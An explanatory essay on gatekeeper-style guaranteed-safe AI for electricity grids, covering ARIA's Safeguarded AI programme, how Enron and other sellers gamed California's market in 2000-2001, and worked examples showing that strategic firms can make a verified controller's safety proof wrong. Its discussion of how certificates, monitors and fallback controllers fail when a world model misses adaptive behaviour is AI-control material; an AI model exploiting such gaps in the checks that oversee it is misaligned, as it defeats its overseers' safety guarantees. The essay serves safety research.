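# Strategic traders and AI agents in a gatekeeper AI's model of the electricity system

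## Gatekeepers, world models and how an electricity market runs

In AI safety research, a gatekeeper is an AI-based safeguard that lets another AI system act only if a checked proof shows that the action satisfies a safety requirement. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, and electricity grids have been a common example of such surroundings since 2024. A grid is also a market, in which the firms that own the power plants decide what price to ask, when to report a plant as broken and what schedule to file. They make these decisions to profit, as sellers in California did in 2000–2001. Anyone who wants to prove a grid controller safe must therefore decide how much the model should include about the firms. It could include a game-theoretic account of each firm's aims and strategies, only a list of the things a firm might do, or little beyond the rules that firms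 must follow.

### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of proposals. A guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes the AI system's surroundings mathematically and predicts what may happen after a given action. The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example by capping the probability of a blackout. The verifier establishes that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. In the strongest case, it produces a certificate, which is a proof that a simple program can check.

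A verifier needs a world model because safety depends mostly on the consequences of a controller's actions. Without one, the verifier can establish only how the controller's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that it never orders a plant to exceed its rated output. It cannot establish whether an order will lead to a blackout, because that depends on how the rest of the grid responds.

David Dalrymple directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) until early 2026. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple wrote the desired guarantee in roughly this form:

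for every C in I, P(the trajectory is unsafe, given C) ≤ p

Here C is one set of starting conditions, I is the possibly infinite set of all conditions the modellers think plausible, and p is the risk that society has agreed to tolerate. The words "for every" distinguish this from testing, which samples finitely many conditions and can miss the one that matters.

Finding such a proof may be very hard, so the plan is to leave the search to powerful AI. Checking a proof is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to trust those lines and can treat the AI that found the proof as a black box. But in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, of May 2026, Nora Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She proposes training a second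 network as the certificate instead. It would serve as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path of the system and so shows that the system settles down.

No checker can establish that the world model is true, and a certificate holds only relative to that model. If the model omits the fact that a power line sags in hot weather, the line can touch a tree even though the proof is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues roughly quantify this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 and a controller that acts every five minutes, that lower bound is about 97 per cent over a day and practically zero over a year. Actual performance could be far better, but the calculation helps to explain two of their precautions. One is to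 certify a system for a limited period only, after which it must be verified again. The other is a runtime monitor, which checks during operation that the world still fits the assumptions of the proof.

Their definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few. This requirement limits where the model boundary can lie, the line between what the model describes and what it leaves out or treats as an outside input. Read literally, the requirement covers traders' reactions whenever they can affect the supply of power.

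### Balance, reserves and the auction

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must always supply as much power as customers are using. When demand exceeds supply, energy from the generators' rotation covers the difference at first. This slows the generators, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its set value (50 cycles a second in Europe, 60 in North America). A small drop is harmless, but after a large one, protective equipment starts to disconnect customers to save the rest of the system. Generators may disconnect too, which makes the shortage worse.

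Operators guard against this with spare capacity. The reserve margin is the capacity available beyond expected peak demand, as a share of that demand. Over seconds and minutes, the amount of spare capacity already running matters most. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, describes these "spinning reserves" as plants that run continuously at partial capacity, ready to make up a sudden shortfall. He considers present practice wastefully cautious because operators lack a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout and keep fossil-fuel plants running when renewable power is abundant. He reports that balancing costs in Britain exceed £3 billion a year.

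Which plants run is in many countries a matter for a wholesale auction, often held the day before. Each owner offers a quantity at a price. The auctioneer stacks the offers from cheapest to dearest and accepts them until they cover demand, and the last accepted offer sets the price for everyone. Take an invented system with five plants and a demand of 950 megawatts (MW) in a given hour:

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Offer (£ per MWh) | Accepted (MW) |
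|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Nuclear | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| Gas North | 300 | 60 | 300 |
| Gas South | 300 | 80 | 150 |
| Oil | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Gas South is the last plant accepted, so all four sellers receive £80 per megawatt-hour. If Gas North spends £60 on fuel per megawatt-hour, it makes £20 on each of the 300 MWh it sells, or £6,000 in the hour. Paying every seller the same price is useful because an owner too small to move that price gains nothing by asking for more than its costs. It receives the market price anyway, and a higher offer only risks losing the sale. Offers then reflect true costs, and the cheapest plants run.

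The auction sets a plan, but actual supply and demand never match it exactly. Clouds may reduce solar output, a boiler may fail, or people may stay up to watch a football match. The system operator, which keeps the grid in balance, corrects the differences in real time by ordering some plants to generate more and others less, and it pays for these changes. The plant-by-plant list of orders is called the dispatch.

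### One decision at the gate

Suppose an AI controller now proposes the dispatch for the five plants, and a gatekeeper checks the proposal. The specification requires the probability of having to cut off customers in the coming hour to stay below one in 10,000. In the world model, demand is 950 MW, and each plant has a one in 1,000 chance of failing within the hour, independently of the others. Plants already running can raise their output within moments, but a cold oil plant needs hours to start.

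The controller first proposes the cheapest plan, which is the auction result. The proof search fails because only Gas South can increase its output, and its spare 150 MW would not cover the loss of the wind farm, the nuclear plant or Gas North. If Gas South fails, nothing else running can replace it. Any one of these four failures would therefore leave customers without power. The risk of this is about four in 1,000, some forty times the limit. Dalrymple wants the software to return such counterexamples so that the AI system can learn from them.

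On the second attempt, the controller starts the oil plant at 50 MW and turns Gas South down to 100 MW. Together, the two plants now hold 350 MW of running reserve, and if any single plant fails, the rest can fill the gap. Customers are at risk only if two or more plants fail in the same hour. There are ten possible pairs, each with a one-in-a-million probability of failing together, so the risk is at most one in 100,000. The certificate is this argument written out case by case. The checker checks the additions and the bound, accepts the certificate, and the orders go out. This plan costs more than the first because the oil plant is expensive to run.

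If the search had run out of time, the gatekeeper would have needed a fallback, because the grid can't be switched off in the meantime. In a design Dalrymple describes for this case, the verifier must certify before each action that a simple backup controller would still very probably be able to return the system to a safe state afterwards. If a certificate doesn't arrive, the backup takes over, which the proof from the previous step already covers. This is the run-time version of the gatekeeper. In the other version, the verifier certifies the whole controller once, before deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues count both as guaranteed-safe designs.

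### Where firms enter the physical system

The certificate for the second plan relied on a figure of 300 MW for Gas North, which the operator got from the plant's owner. The choices of people and companies affect the physical grid through several kinds of statements like this. Offers determine which plants run. Declared outages determine how much capacity the plan counts as available. Schedules, in which firms state how much power they will put in or take out each hour, determine where the operator expects power to flow and how much it needs to hold in reserve.

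A strategic agent is a person, firm or AI system that chooses its actions based on how it expects others, including the controller, to respond. Weather is not strategic, and neither is a household boiling a kettle. The owner of Gas North is strategic if it works out how its statements affect the price. It might declare 160 of its 300 MW out of order. The other plants cheaper than oil can supply 800 MW, and Gas North's remaining 140 MW brings the total to 940 MW, so the auctioneer must accept 10 MW of oil and the price rises to £200. Gas North then sells less than half as much, but its profit rises from £6,000 to £19,600. Or it might keep all 300 MW available and raise its offer to £199. It would then be the last plant accepted, selling 150 MW for a profit of £20,850.

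An agent's best response is the action that pays it most, given what the others do. Of Gas North's three options here (honesty, the false outage and the high offer), the high offer is the best response. If a regulator capped gas plants' offers at £100, the high offer would bring in at most £6,000, and the false outage would become the best response.

The two tricks affect the safety proof differently. The high offer changes payments but leaves the operator 1,300 MW of working plant to call on. The false outage cuts declared capacity to 1,140 MW and the reserve margin from 37 per cent to 20 per cent. If the wind farm then failed, 840 MW would be left to serve a demand of 950 MW. No dispatch of the declared plants can therefore meet the specification, so the gatekeeper cannot approve any. In this small example, a rule meant to hold down prices has pushed a profit-seeking firm towards the choice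 that endangers supply.

The world model could give the outage a probability based on past breakdowns, as an engineer usually would, but that record comes from times when a breakdown may not have been profitable. The model could instead use nondeterminism, which means listing the behaviours an agent might show without giving them probabilities, so that the proof must hold for each. For example, it could allow Gas North to declare any outage from zero to 50 MW. With 50 MW out, the remaining 1,250 MW can just absorb the loss of a 300 MW plant if the operator keeps enough of it running, so a certificate exists whichever outage Gas North declares. If the range extends to 51 MW, no certificate exists. The certificate therefore depends on the modeller's justification for stopping at 50 MW.

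### Where ARIA's programme stands

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis listed grid balancing first among possible demonstrations of a gatekeeper, ahead of supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. Its energy tasks were real-time dispatch, demand forecasting, updating network models and long-term planning of transmission lines, none of which concerns offers or prices. Dalrymple also wanted application areas that science already understands in principle but that are difficult because they have so many parts. Power engineering fits that description better than the behavior of traders does.

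ARIA gave the programme £59 million. The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams across the UK would work on applications. One Oxford project, which the university describes in *SAGEflex*, deals with devices at the edge of the grid. There are too many of them to dispatch centrally, so researchers have turned to many learning agents that act in parallel. System operators have not adopted these methods because the methods lack safety guarantees.

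The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now expected many of the abilities needed for the gatekeeper workflow to arrive by default, so a dedicated team to train AI for it seemed much less valuable to him. ARIA dropped that part of the programme, worth £18 million, and put the money into general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration became a formally verified firewall, partly to protect power grids and other infrastructure whose control links now run over the internet. He has since become technical adviser, and Ammann has succeeded him as director.

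Ammann's thesis of May 2026 puts cybersecurity first. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than it once seemed, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Her list of possible applications still includes energy-system dispatch, forecasting, grid modelling and transmission planning. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. ARIA has abandoned the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as grids, though the first-phase projects will continue to their scheduled end and a few may win extensions. A new funding round, advertised by Innovate UK Business Connect in *ARIA* and open from 4 September to 31 October 2026, is also for security work. It offers £2.5–3.5 million per team for security-critical software with machine-checked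 proofs.

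## How sellers exploited California's electricity market in 2000–2001

California's wholesale electricity market opened in April 1998 and worked well for two years. From May 2000, prices were far above the cost of generation, and by the following spring the state had suffered repeated blackouts and its largest utility was bankrupt. Few episodes show in such detail how firms adapt to a grid's rules. Internal memos from Enron, a Texas energy trader that collapsed in December 2001, describe what its traders did, and investigators later made more than 130 sellers answer questions under oath. The fullest account is *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), the final staff report of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power sales in the United States.

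### The rules

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric dominated the old system. After a state law of September 1996 opened the industry to competition, the three utilities sold their oil- and gas-fired plants to firms that had no duty to serve particular customers. The utilities had to sell the output of their remaining plants into a new day-ahead auction, the California Power Exchange, and buy from it all the power their customers needed. As in the five-plant example, the exchange paid every seller the same price in each hour. The utilities could not sign long-term contracts to fix their costs, so they depended almost entirely on spot prices.

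A separate body, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), ran most of the transmission grid. Every morning, each firm that used the grid had to send CAISO a balanced schedule for the next day, with as much generation as consumption. If the schedules exceeded a line's capacity, CAISO charged firms for using the line and paid firms that scheduled power in the opposite direction. On the day itself, CAISO held a real-time market to cover the difference between schedules and actual demand. Its designers expected this market to supply less than 5 per cent of the energy.

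California froze retail electricity prices. While wholesale power cost less than the frozen rate, the utilities used the difference to pay off old investments. Because of the freeze, most customers had no reason to use less power when wholesale prices rose. In the wholesale market, CAISO rejected real-time offers above a cap, which was $750 per megawatt-hour (MWh) until July 2000, then $500, and $250 from 7 August. Neighbouring states had no such cap.

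Average wholesale prices under these rules were $29 per MWh in 1998 and $31 in 1999. Then the trouble began:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2000 | Wholesale prices start to rise far above fuel costs |
| 14 June 2000 | Blackouts hit 97,000 customers around San Francisco during a heat wave |
| 8–15 December 2000 | FERC lets CAISO pay more than $250 and frees the utilities from the exchange |
| 17–18 January 2001 | Blackouts hit several hundred thousand customers; the governor declares a state of emergency |
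| 19–20 March 2001 | Blackouts hit 1.5 million customers |
| April 2001 | PG&E files for bankruptcy |
| 7–8 May 2001 | Blackouts hit about 167,000 customers |
| September 2001 | Prices are back to normal, after FERC extended price controls to the whole West in June |

### Missing demand and "Fat Boy"

The practice that troubled the grid operator, CAISO, most came from the buyers. PG&E expected to pay no more than the price cap in real time, so it saw no reason to pay more than that on the day-ahead exchange. It bid for its full demand there only at low prices and left CAISO to find whatever power it still needed. FERC's staff reconstructed one such hour, from noon on 26 August 2000, when PG&E expected to need 9,060 MW. PG&E offered to buy all of it at up to $75 per MWh, but only half at $200. The exchange cleared at $249.39, so PG&E bought 3,813 MW there and left more than 5,200 MW to the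 real-time market.

PG&E was so large that buying less on the exchange also lowered the price of what it still bought there. Economists call this monopsony power. In *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues list one buyer's attempt to use it among the reasons traders failed to close the gaps between day-ahead and real-time prices after May 2000.

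Because of underscheduling, CAISO had to find thousands of megawatts at short notice in a real-time market meant for small corrections. When offers in that market ran out, CAISO bought power outside it, where no price cap applied. In early December 2000, CAISO declared emergencies on four consecutive days and asked FERC for permission to charge the cost of its most expensive purchases to the firms that had underscheduled.

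Enron's "Fat Boy" strategy was a response to the utilities' behaviour. A trader could often sell power for more in real time than on the exchange, but the balance rule barred it from scheduling generation without matching demand. The trader therefore overstated its customers' demand. For example, if Enron's customers were going to use 500 MW, it would schedule 1,000 MW of both demand and generation. Its suppliers would deliver the full 1,000 MW, and CAISO would pay the real-time price for the metered surplus of 500 MW. According to CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002), Enron routinely overstated its demand by 500 to 1,000 MW during 2000, roughly as much as its real customers used.

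Traders adopted and dropped this strategy within days. On 20 and 21 May 2000, unexpectedly high demand drove the real-time price to the $750 cap while the exchange price stayed between $40 and $50. On 22 May, Enron and Powerex, the trading arm of British Columbia's public utility, overscheduled by 1,000 to 2,000 MW. They did so again on 23 May, but the real-time price had dropped to around $200 and the exchange price had climbed to between $300 and $500. They would have earned more on the exchange, and for a time they stopped overscheduling, so a model fitted to their behaviour on 22 May would have been wrong within two days.

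These schedules paired real power with fictitious customers. CAISO's analysts argued that Fat Boy narrowed the shortfall the utilities had created, and that it could not mislead the operators, who relied on their own measurements of demand. Reliant, a Texas company that owned plants in California, told FERC's staff that CAISO had created an artificial delivery point so that Reliant could file a balanced schedule without any customers. The staff still concluded that Fat Boy broke the market's general rule against "gaming", but they considered underscheduling a far greater concern because it led directly to reliability problems.

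Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2006) conclude in *Inefficiencies and Market Power in Financial Arbitrage* that most firms avoided trading on the price gaps because they were unsure what penalties the regulators would impose. A firm's best response thus depended on its guess about enforcement as well as on the prices.

### "Death Star" and payments for imaginary relief

Two lawyers working for Enron, Christian Yoder and Stephen Hall, described the traders' strategies in memos dated 6 and 8 December 2000. FERC published the memos in May 2002, and senators read from them at a hearing that month (Senate Commerce Committee, *Examining Enron*, 2004). The memos are strong evidence of the traders' intent, but less reliable on the details of the strategies. Richard Sanders, the Enron lawyer who received them, testified that he quickly ordered the practices stopped, but he doubted that Hall had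 described them completely or accurately (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawyer says he warned Enron officials*).

With Death Star, the memo explained, Enron collected congestion payments "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion". Suppose other firms had scheduled more power from north to south than the lines could carry:

1. Enron scheduled power in the opposite direction, entering California at its southern border and leaving at its northern one.
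2. CAISO's software counted this as relief for the overloaded line and awarded Enron a payment.
3. Enron scheduled the same quantity back to its starting point over lines outside CAISO's control.
4. The whole schedule now formed a loop, so no plant generated anything for it and no customer used anything from it.

The strategy worked because CAISO paid for scheduled rather than measured flows and could see only the part of the loop on its own lines. Enron's partners included city utilities and companies in other states, whose lines helped hide the rest.

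The payments were small. CAISO's analysts searched for imports and exports of equal size that the same firm had scheduled at the same time. They found about $2.8 million in payments to Enron that might have come from loops, including $484,000 on the routes the memos described. Other firms had received another $11.7 million in such payments by 2002. Some of these schedules may have been genuine, since the records seldom showed where the power came from and where it went. The search also missed any loop that a firm had split into unequal pieces or shared with a partner.

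FERC's staff and CAISO's operators differed on whether the loops endangered the grid. The staff wrote that congestion schemes generally raise prices without affecting actual power flows. The operators were more concerned, because they could not verify that both halves of a loop would happen at the same time. If they cut the import at one border in an emergency, they also removed the export that was supposed to relieve a line elsewhere. A world model that treated every schedule as a physical flow would have shown spare capacity on a full line.

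A related scheme, "Load Shift", shows how hard it is to infer a scheme's effect from the trader's motive. Enron had paid $3.6 million for 62 per cent of the rights to congestion revenue on Path 26, one of the two main links between northern and southern California. It then overstated its demand in the south and understated it in the north to make the line look busier. The rights brought in about $34 million, but CAISO found that only about 2 per cent of this came from hours in which Enron's own schedules could have caused the congestion. CAISO's monitors attributed the pattern of congestion mainly to how northern utilities minimised their costs. Enron may still have raised the congestion price slightly, which CAISO estimated earned it at most $1.4–3.2 million.

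### "Ricochet" and the way around the cap

Ricochet exploited the fact that CAISO's market had a price cap and neighbouring markets did not. A trader bought power on the California exchange the day before delivery and sent it to an out-of-state partner, which took a fee. The trader then brought the power back and sold it to CAISO at the last minute, often as an import bought outside the regular market. The cap did not apply to such purchases, and sellers knew CAISO would pay almost anything to avoid a blackout. FERC's staff called this an exercise of market power, meaning a seller's ability to raise the price profitably above the competitive level. They listed ten participants that may have made close to $10 million this way in the first week of December 2000. The ten included public bodies such as the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power and the federal Bonneville Power Administration.

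It is less clear how often Ricochet earned sellers more than the cap. FERC's staff wrote that out-of-market purchases typically cost more than the cap. According to CAISO, however, imports rarely did so until late November 2000, when soaring gas prices forced it to pay more than $250 to get enough power. By CAISO's figures, Ricochet did little to raise import prices above the cap during the summer, when prices first rose sharply.

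Traders could also export power and leave it outside California. Sheldon Rampton, writing for a media watchdog when the memos came out, quoted one on buying at $250 and selling for $1,200. According to the memo, the only problem was "a public relations risk", since such exports might have contributed to an emergency the day before. From May to October 2000, California's exports were about 200 per cent higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999. FERC's staff regarded a genuine export as rational and legal for each firm, even though the exports together added to the shortage. Whereas a cap on offers in the invented system pushed Gas North towards a false outage, California's cap made it profitable to send power out of the state, which removed it from the operator's plan for the next day.

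### Withholding

A seller can use market power by withholding, which means keeping available capacity off the market or pricing it so high that nobody buys it. When supply is tight, even a medium-sized owner can become a pivotal supplier, meaning that the operator cannot meet demand without its capacity. A pivotal supplier can ask for the highest price the rules allow and still sell.

FERC's staff found that prices in summer 2000 often exceeded $500 per MWh, although gas prices justified only about $75. An analysis submitted by California's state agencies and utilities traced these prices to particular bids. Dynegy, Mirant, Reliant and Williams, four of the state's five large generating firms, had offered units at or near $750 in May and June. In September, after CAISO had lowered the cap to $250, they offered the same units below $200, even though their fuel costs had risen. The average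 gas price rose over those months from $3.71 to $5.98 per million British thermal units, which raised an inefficient plant's fuel cost from about $56 to $90 per MWh.

The fifth firm, Duke, bid much closer to its costs that summer. The staff suggested this may be because Duke had already committed much of its output under forward contracts, so it had less to gain from a high spot price. If so, firms with similar plants, operating under the same rules, had different best responses because of contracts that a grid operator would not normally see.

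The sellers replied that no rule required them to bid at cost. They argued that a plant with limited permitted running hours should save them for the days with the highest prices. They also argued that owners were justified in charging a high price for a unit's last few megawatts, because they must buy replacement power if the unit breaks down. FERC's staff accepted that severe scarcity justified prices well above running costs and considered $250 reasonable for August and September, but not $750 in May, when demand and costs were both lower.

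The clearest case of physical withholding is Reliant's. Its employees cut the capacity they offered to the exchange for delivery on 21 June 2000 by about 1,000 MW, and they restored little of it for the following day. Reliant carried out optional maintenance on units that it would otherwise have offered. CAISO declared emergencies on six days that June, but not on the 21st or 22nd, so the withholding raised what buyers paid on days when the grid could spare the capacity. It would have mattered far more a week later, when CAISO declared emergencies on four consecutive days. In a January 2003 settlement, Reliant agreed to pay about $13.8 million, which FERC based on the largest effect the withholding could have had.

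### How much of the bill was market power

To measure market power, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated what electricity would have cost without it, using data from June 1998 to October 2000. They ranked the fossil-fuel plants by running cost, allowed for random breakdowns and calculated the running cost of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand. That cost is the price a competitive market would have produced. They then divided actual spending into production costs, competitive rents (what cheaper plants earn above their costs at the competitive price) and payments due to market power.

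Suppose each plant in the five-plant system normally offers power at its running cost, so the competitive price is £80. When Gas North raises its offer to £199, customers pay £189,050 for the hour. Production costs account for £35,000 of this, competitive rents for £44,000, and market power for the remaining £110,050. Production costs are also £3,000 higher than necessary, because the more expensive Gas South now generates power that Gas North could have supplied.

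California's spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in summer 1999 to $8.98 billion in summer 2000. Borenstein and colleagues attributed 21 per cent of the increase (about $1.5 billion) to production costs, 20 per cent (about $1.4 billion) to competitive rents and 59 per cent (about $4.1 billion) to market power. If market-power payments had stayed at their 1999 level, spending would still have more than doubled, to about $4.9 billion.

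Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn (2002) simulated competitive prices for summer 2000 in a similar way, accounting for gas prices, demand, imports and emission permits. Actual prices were again far higher. They then examined how much electricity plants generated when prices were high, and found that sellers had left idle some capacity that a firm without market power would have run at a profit.

Scott Harvey and William Hogan objected that such simulations make power plants look more flexible than they are. A real plant may need many hours to start and can change its output only at a limited rate. Its owner must decide whether to run it before knowing the price, and a transmission limit or an air-quality rule may restrict its output. A model that omits these constraints underestimates the competitive price and wrongly counts some idle capacity as withheld. Harvey and Hogan argued that modest changes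 in the assumptions could account for much of the measured gap.

Mansur's later study of the Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland market, *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets*, supports part of this. For the summer after that market's restructuring, the common method put actual production costs 13 to 21 per cent above the competitive level. Mansur showed that this method overstated the loss because it ignored the plants' constraints. However, his result concerns wasted production cost, whereas most of the money in dispute in California was a transfer from buyers to sellers.

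Joskow and Kahn repeated their analysis with better data and stood by their conclusion. Borenstein and colleagues found nearly competitive prices in the low-demand months of the first two years. If their method simply mistook start-up times for market power, it should have done so in those months too. In an earlier version, *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2000), Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak also argued that their calculation gave a lower bound. FERC's comparison of May bids with September bids doesn't depend on a simulation.

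Plant constraints bind harder in a tight summer, so the true share could be well below 59 per cent. But constraints could explain the whole amount only if they cost buyers some $4 billion more in 2000 than in 1999, at largely the same plants. Large-scale market power is the better explanation, though the exact figure is unreliable. The dispute also shows how hard it is to tell why capacity is idle. Experts with months of records could not agree on how much of it was strategic, and a grid controller would have to judge within minutes.

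### Gas, permits and credit

Some of the cost that the simulations counted as ordinary resulted from gas trading. Gas-fired plants usually set the price of electricity in California, so a rise in the gas price raised what almost every seller of power received. FERC's staff examined the gas market at Topock, on the border with Arizona, where Reliant bought fuel for its plants. Reliant often bought and sold many times what it needed in quick bursts, which drove the price up. It sold gas near the peak, which lowered the net cost of the fuel it kept.

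The staff estimated that without this trading, gas would have been about $8.54 per MMBtu cheaper in December 2000 and $1.69 cheaper on average over nine months. A plant that burns 10 MMBtu per megawatt-hour would have paid about $85 more per MWh in December. FERC's rules on gas sales did not prohibit the practice. Five other companies admitted that their employees had reported false gas trades to the publications that compile price indices. Scarcity also raised the price of gas, because a pipeline rupture had reduced deliveries, and the staff could not determine how much of the price was due to scarcity.

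Power plants around Los Angeles needed permits for the nitrogen oxides they emitted, and the price of permits rose roughly tenfold between 1999 and 2000. Each extra hour of generation used up permits, so the higher permit price raised the running cost of the last plant needed to meet demand, and with it the electricity price for everyone. Owners also had a legitimate reason to hold back plants with few permits left, which made it harder to prove that they were withholding power to raise prices. However, FERC's staff noted that permit costs rose steadily through 2000, while the highest bids came early in the summer.

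The third link was the utilities' credit. PG&E and Edison were paying between 11 and 50 cents per kilowatt-hour on the spot market and could charge their customers only 6.7 cents. As their debts grew, sellers began to doubt that they would be paid. In February 2001 Duke asked $3,880 per MWh for some of its power and said the bid included a premium for credit risk and was meant to help it recover money it was already owed. Some small generators that the utilities had not paid stopped producing, which contributed to the March blackouts. Because electricity firms in California moved the gas price themselves and unpaid bills led generators to shut down, a controller's model of the grid could miss important effects if it treated gas prices, permits and credit as outside inputs, as it normally would.

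### What caused the blackouts

FERC's staff concluded that the root causes of the crisis were a supply shortfall and a "fatally flawed" market design. Drought had reduced the cheap hydropower that California normally imported from the Pacific Northwest, demand had grown, and the state had built few new plants. The staff also concluded that sellers' manipulation would not have succeeded without the shortfall and the flawed design.

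They also found no evidence that the schemes in the Enron memos had contributed to the blackouts. CAISO had reached the same conclusion about the winter of 2000–2001 in a November 2002 report, which blamed the limited supply that owners had made available and the limited capacity of the lines from southern to northern California. CAISO wrote the report partly to rebut Robert McCullough, an energy consultant who had told a state committee that Enron's strategies did play a role. Neither finding settles whether owners withheld working plants. Owners could have made less supply available because plants were broken or because they kept working plants idle, and FERC's staff left physical withholding, apart from the Reliant case, to a separate investigation. The study by Borenstein and colleagues can't settle the question either, because its data end in October 2000.

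In recordings that became public in 2005, an Enron trader asks the operator of a small power plant in Las Vegas to find a reason to go offline. The plant shut down as requested on 17 January 2001, the first day of that month's blackouts. It could produce about 50 MW, less than 0.2 per cent of California's demand of around 28,000 MW. That was too little to cause the blackouts, even if all of it had gone to California, but CAISO was already cutting off customers that day for lack of power.

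## The argument that traders must be in the model, and the sceptic's conclusion from it

A grid operator who modelled California's sellers on their behaviour in 1999 would have been badly wrong about the summer of 2000. The sellers owned largely the same plants, but scarcity had made different behaviour profitable. Cases like this suggest a general argument that the safety proof for an AI controller must include an account of how traders make their choices:

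1. The proof must cover every effect that bears on the safety specification.
2. Traders' choices affect how much power is available, so they bear on the specification.
3. Those choices depend on the controller and on the rules it applies.
4. Therefore, a description of traders as fixed, or as random with fixed probabilities, cannot be relied on to stay true once the controller is operating. The model must allow for their response.

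No published work seems to state the argument in this form. It is a reconstruction based on the behaviour of California's sellers, and on Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI and their remark about car drivers.

The definition requires the world model to cover every relevant effect. The paper says that in many cases the model will probably have to include human behaviour. In its outline of a verified self-driving car, the model describes how other road users behave and what people want.

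Traders clearly can affect the supply of power. In California, Reliant alone took about 1,000 MW off the market for a day. FERC's staff found no evidence that Enron's schemes caused a blackout, but the premise requires only that traders' choices can change the probability of one.

The argument depends most on the claim that traders respond to the controller. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But they add that other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars, and the estimate might then no longer hold. For instance, drivers who learn that the car always brakes lose little by cutting in front of it, and the test miles would have been driven before they learned this.

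Dalrymple and colleagues use the example to show the limits of testing, but it applies equally to a proof. If the modellers based their description of other drivers on those million miles, a proof with no errors could still give the wrong answer. Traders also have stronger reasons to adapt than drivers do, because adapting is their job. Enron and Powerex adopted a new scheduling strategy and dropped it within days. The economist Robert Lucas described the same problem in public policy in 1976. He argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may no longer hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

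Learning the model from data would not avoid this. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write a sufficiently accurate model of something like the world economy by hand, and they expect machine learning to do much of the modelling. They also warn that many learning methods make confident errors in new situations. Switching on a new controller creates such a situation for everyone who trades with it, and all the training data come from before the switch.

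The argument rules out only descriptions that don't allow for a response from the traders. It does not yet show that the proof needs game theory. A game-theoretic model predicts the traders' response, but a long enough list of possible behaviours could include that response without predicting it.

### One firm with four generating units

A small example shows how far a proof can go wrong. Demand for the coming hour is 1,000 MW. One firm owns four 100 MW units, and other firms reliably supply 800 MW. Each of the four units costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and has a 5 per cent chance of failing during the hour, independently of the others. When more than 1,000 MW is available, competition keeps the price at $30. When 1,000 MW or less is available, the grid needs every working unit, and the price rises to a cap of $750, the level of California's cap until July 2000. A unit that the firm holds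 back cannot return within the hour.

If the firm offers all four units, customers lose power only when fewer than two of them work:

P(blackout) = 0.05⁴ + 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.00048, or 0.048 per cent

When the price is $30, the firm earns nothing above its costs. It makes a profit only when enough of its own units break down to push the price to the cap. There is a 1.35 per cent chance that two units keep running and earn $144,000 between them, and a 0.0475 per cent chance that only one keeps running and earns $72,000. The expected profit is about $1,984.

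If the firm offers only two units, capacity can never exceed 1,000 MW, so the price is always $750. On average 190 MW will be running, at a margin of $720 per megawatt-hour, for an expected profit of $136,800. But customers then lose power unless both units work, and the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent.

| Units offered | Expected profit in the hour | Probability of a blackout |
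|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1,984 | 0.048% |
| 3 | $20,007 | 0.725% |
| 2 | $136,800 | 9.75% |
| 1 | $68,400 | 100% |

Offering two units is the firm's best response, and it makes a blackout about 200 times more likely than offering all four. Yet the firm does not want a blackout. When one of its two units fails, it sells half as much and loses $72,000, so it would willingly pay for better maintenance. An analyst who looked only for firms that wanted to damage the grid would miss this risk.

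Suppose the specification caps the probability of a blackout at 0.1 per cent. An engineer describes the firm as four units, each with a 5 per cent failure rate, and before deployment the verifier certifies the controller with a blackout probability of 0.048 per cent. The proof is valid, but it falsely assumes that the firm will offer all four units.

A gatekeeper that checked each hour's dispatch separately would find that only two units were available and that no plan met the limit, so it would approve none. Rejecting every plan would not help customers, because the missing units could not return in time and any backup controller would face the same shortage.

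The firm's best choice also changes when the controller acts. Suppose the controller has learned from experience that the firm offers two units, and then buys another 100 MW of perfectly reliable reserve. If the firm went on offering two, customers would lose power only when both failed, with a probability of 0.25 per cent. But the price would fall to $30 whenever both units worked, and the firm's expected profit would drop to $6,840. The firm can restore the shortage and make $68,400 by holding back a third unit, so that it offers only one. The probability of a blackout is then 5 per cent, twenty times what the controller expected from the firm's past behaviour.

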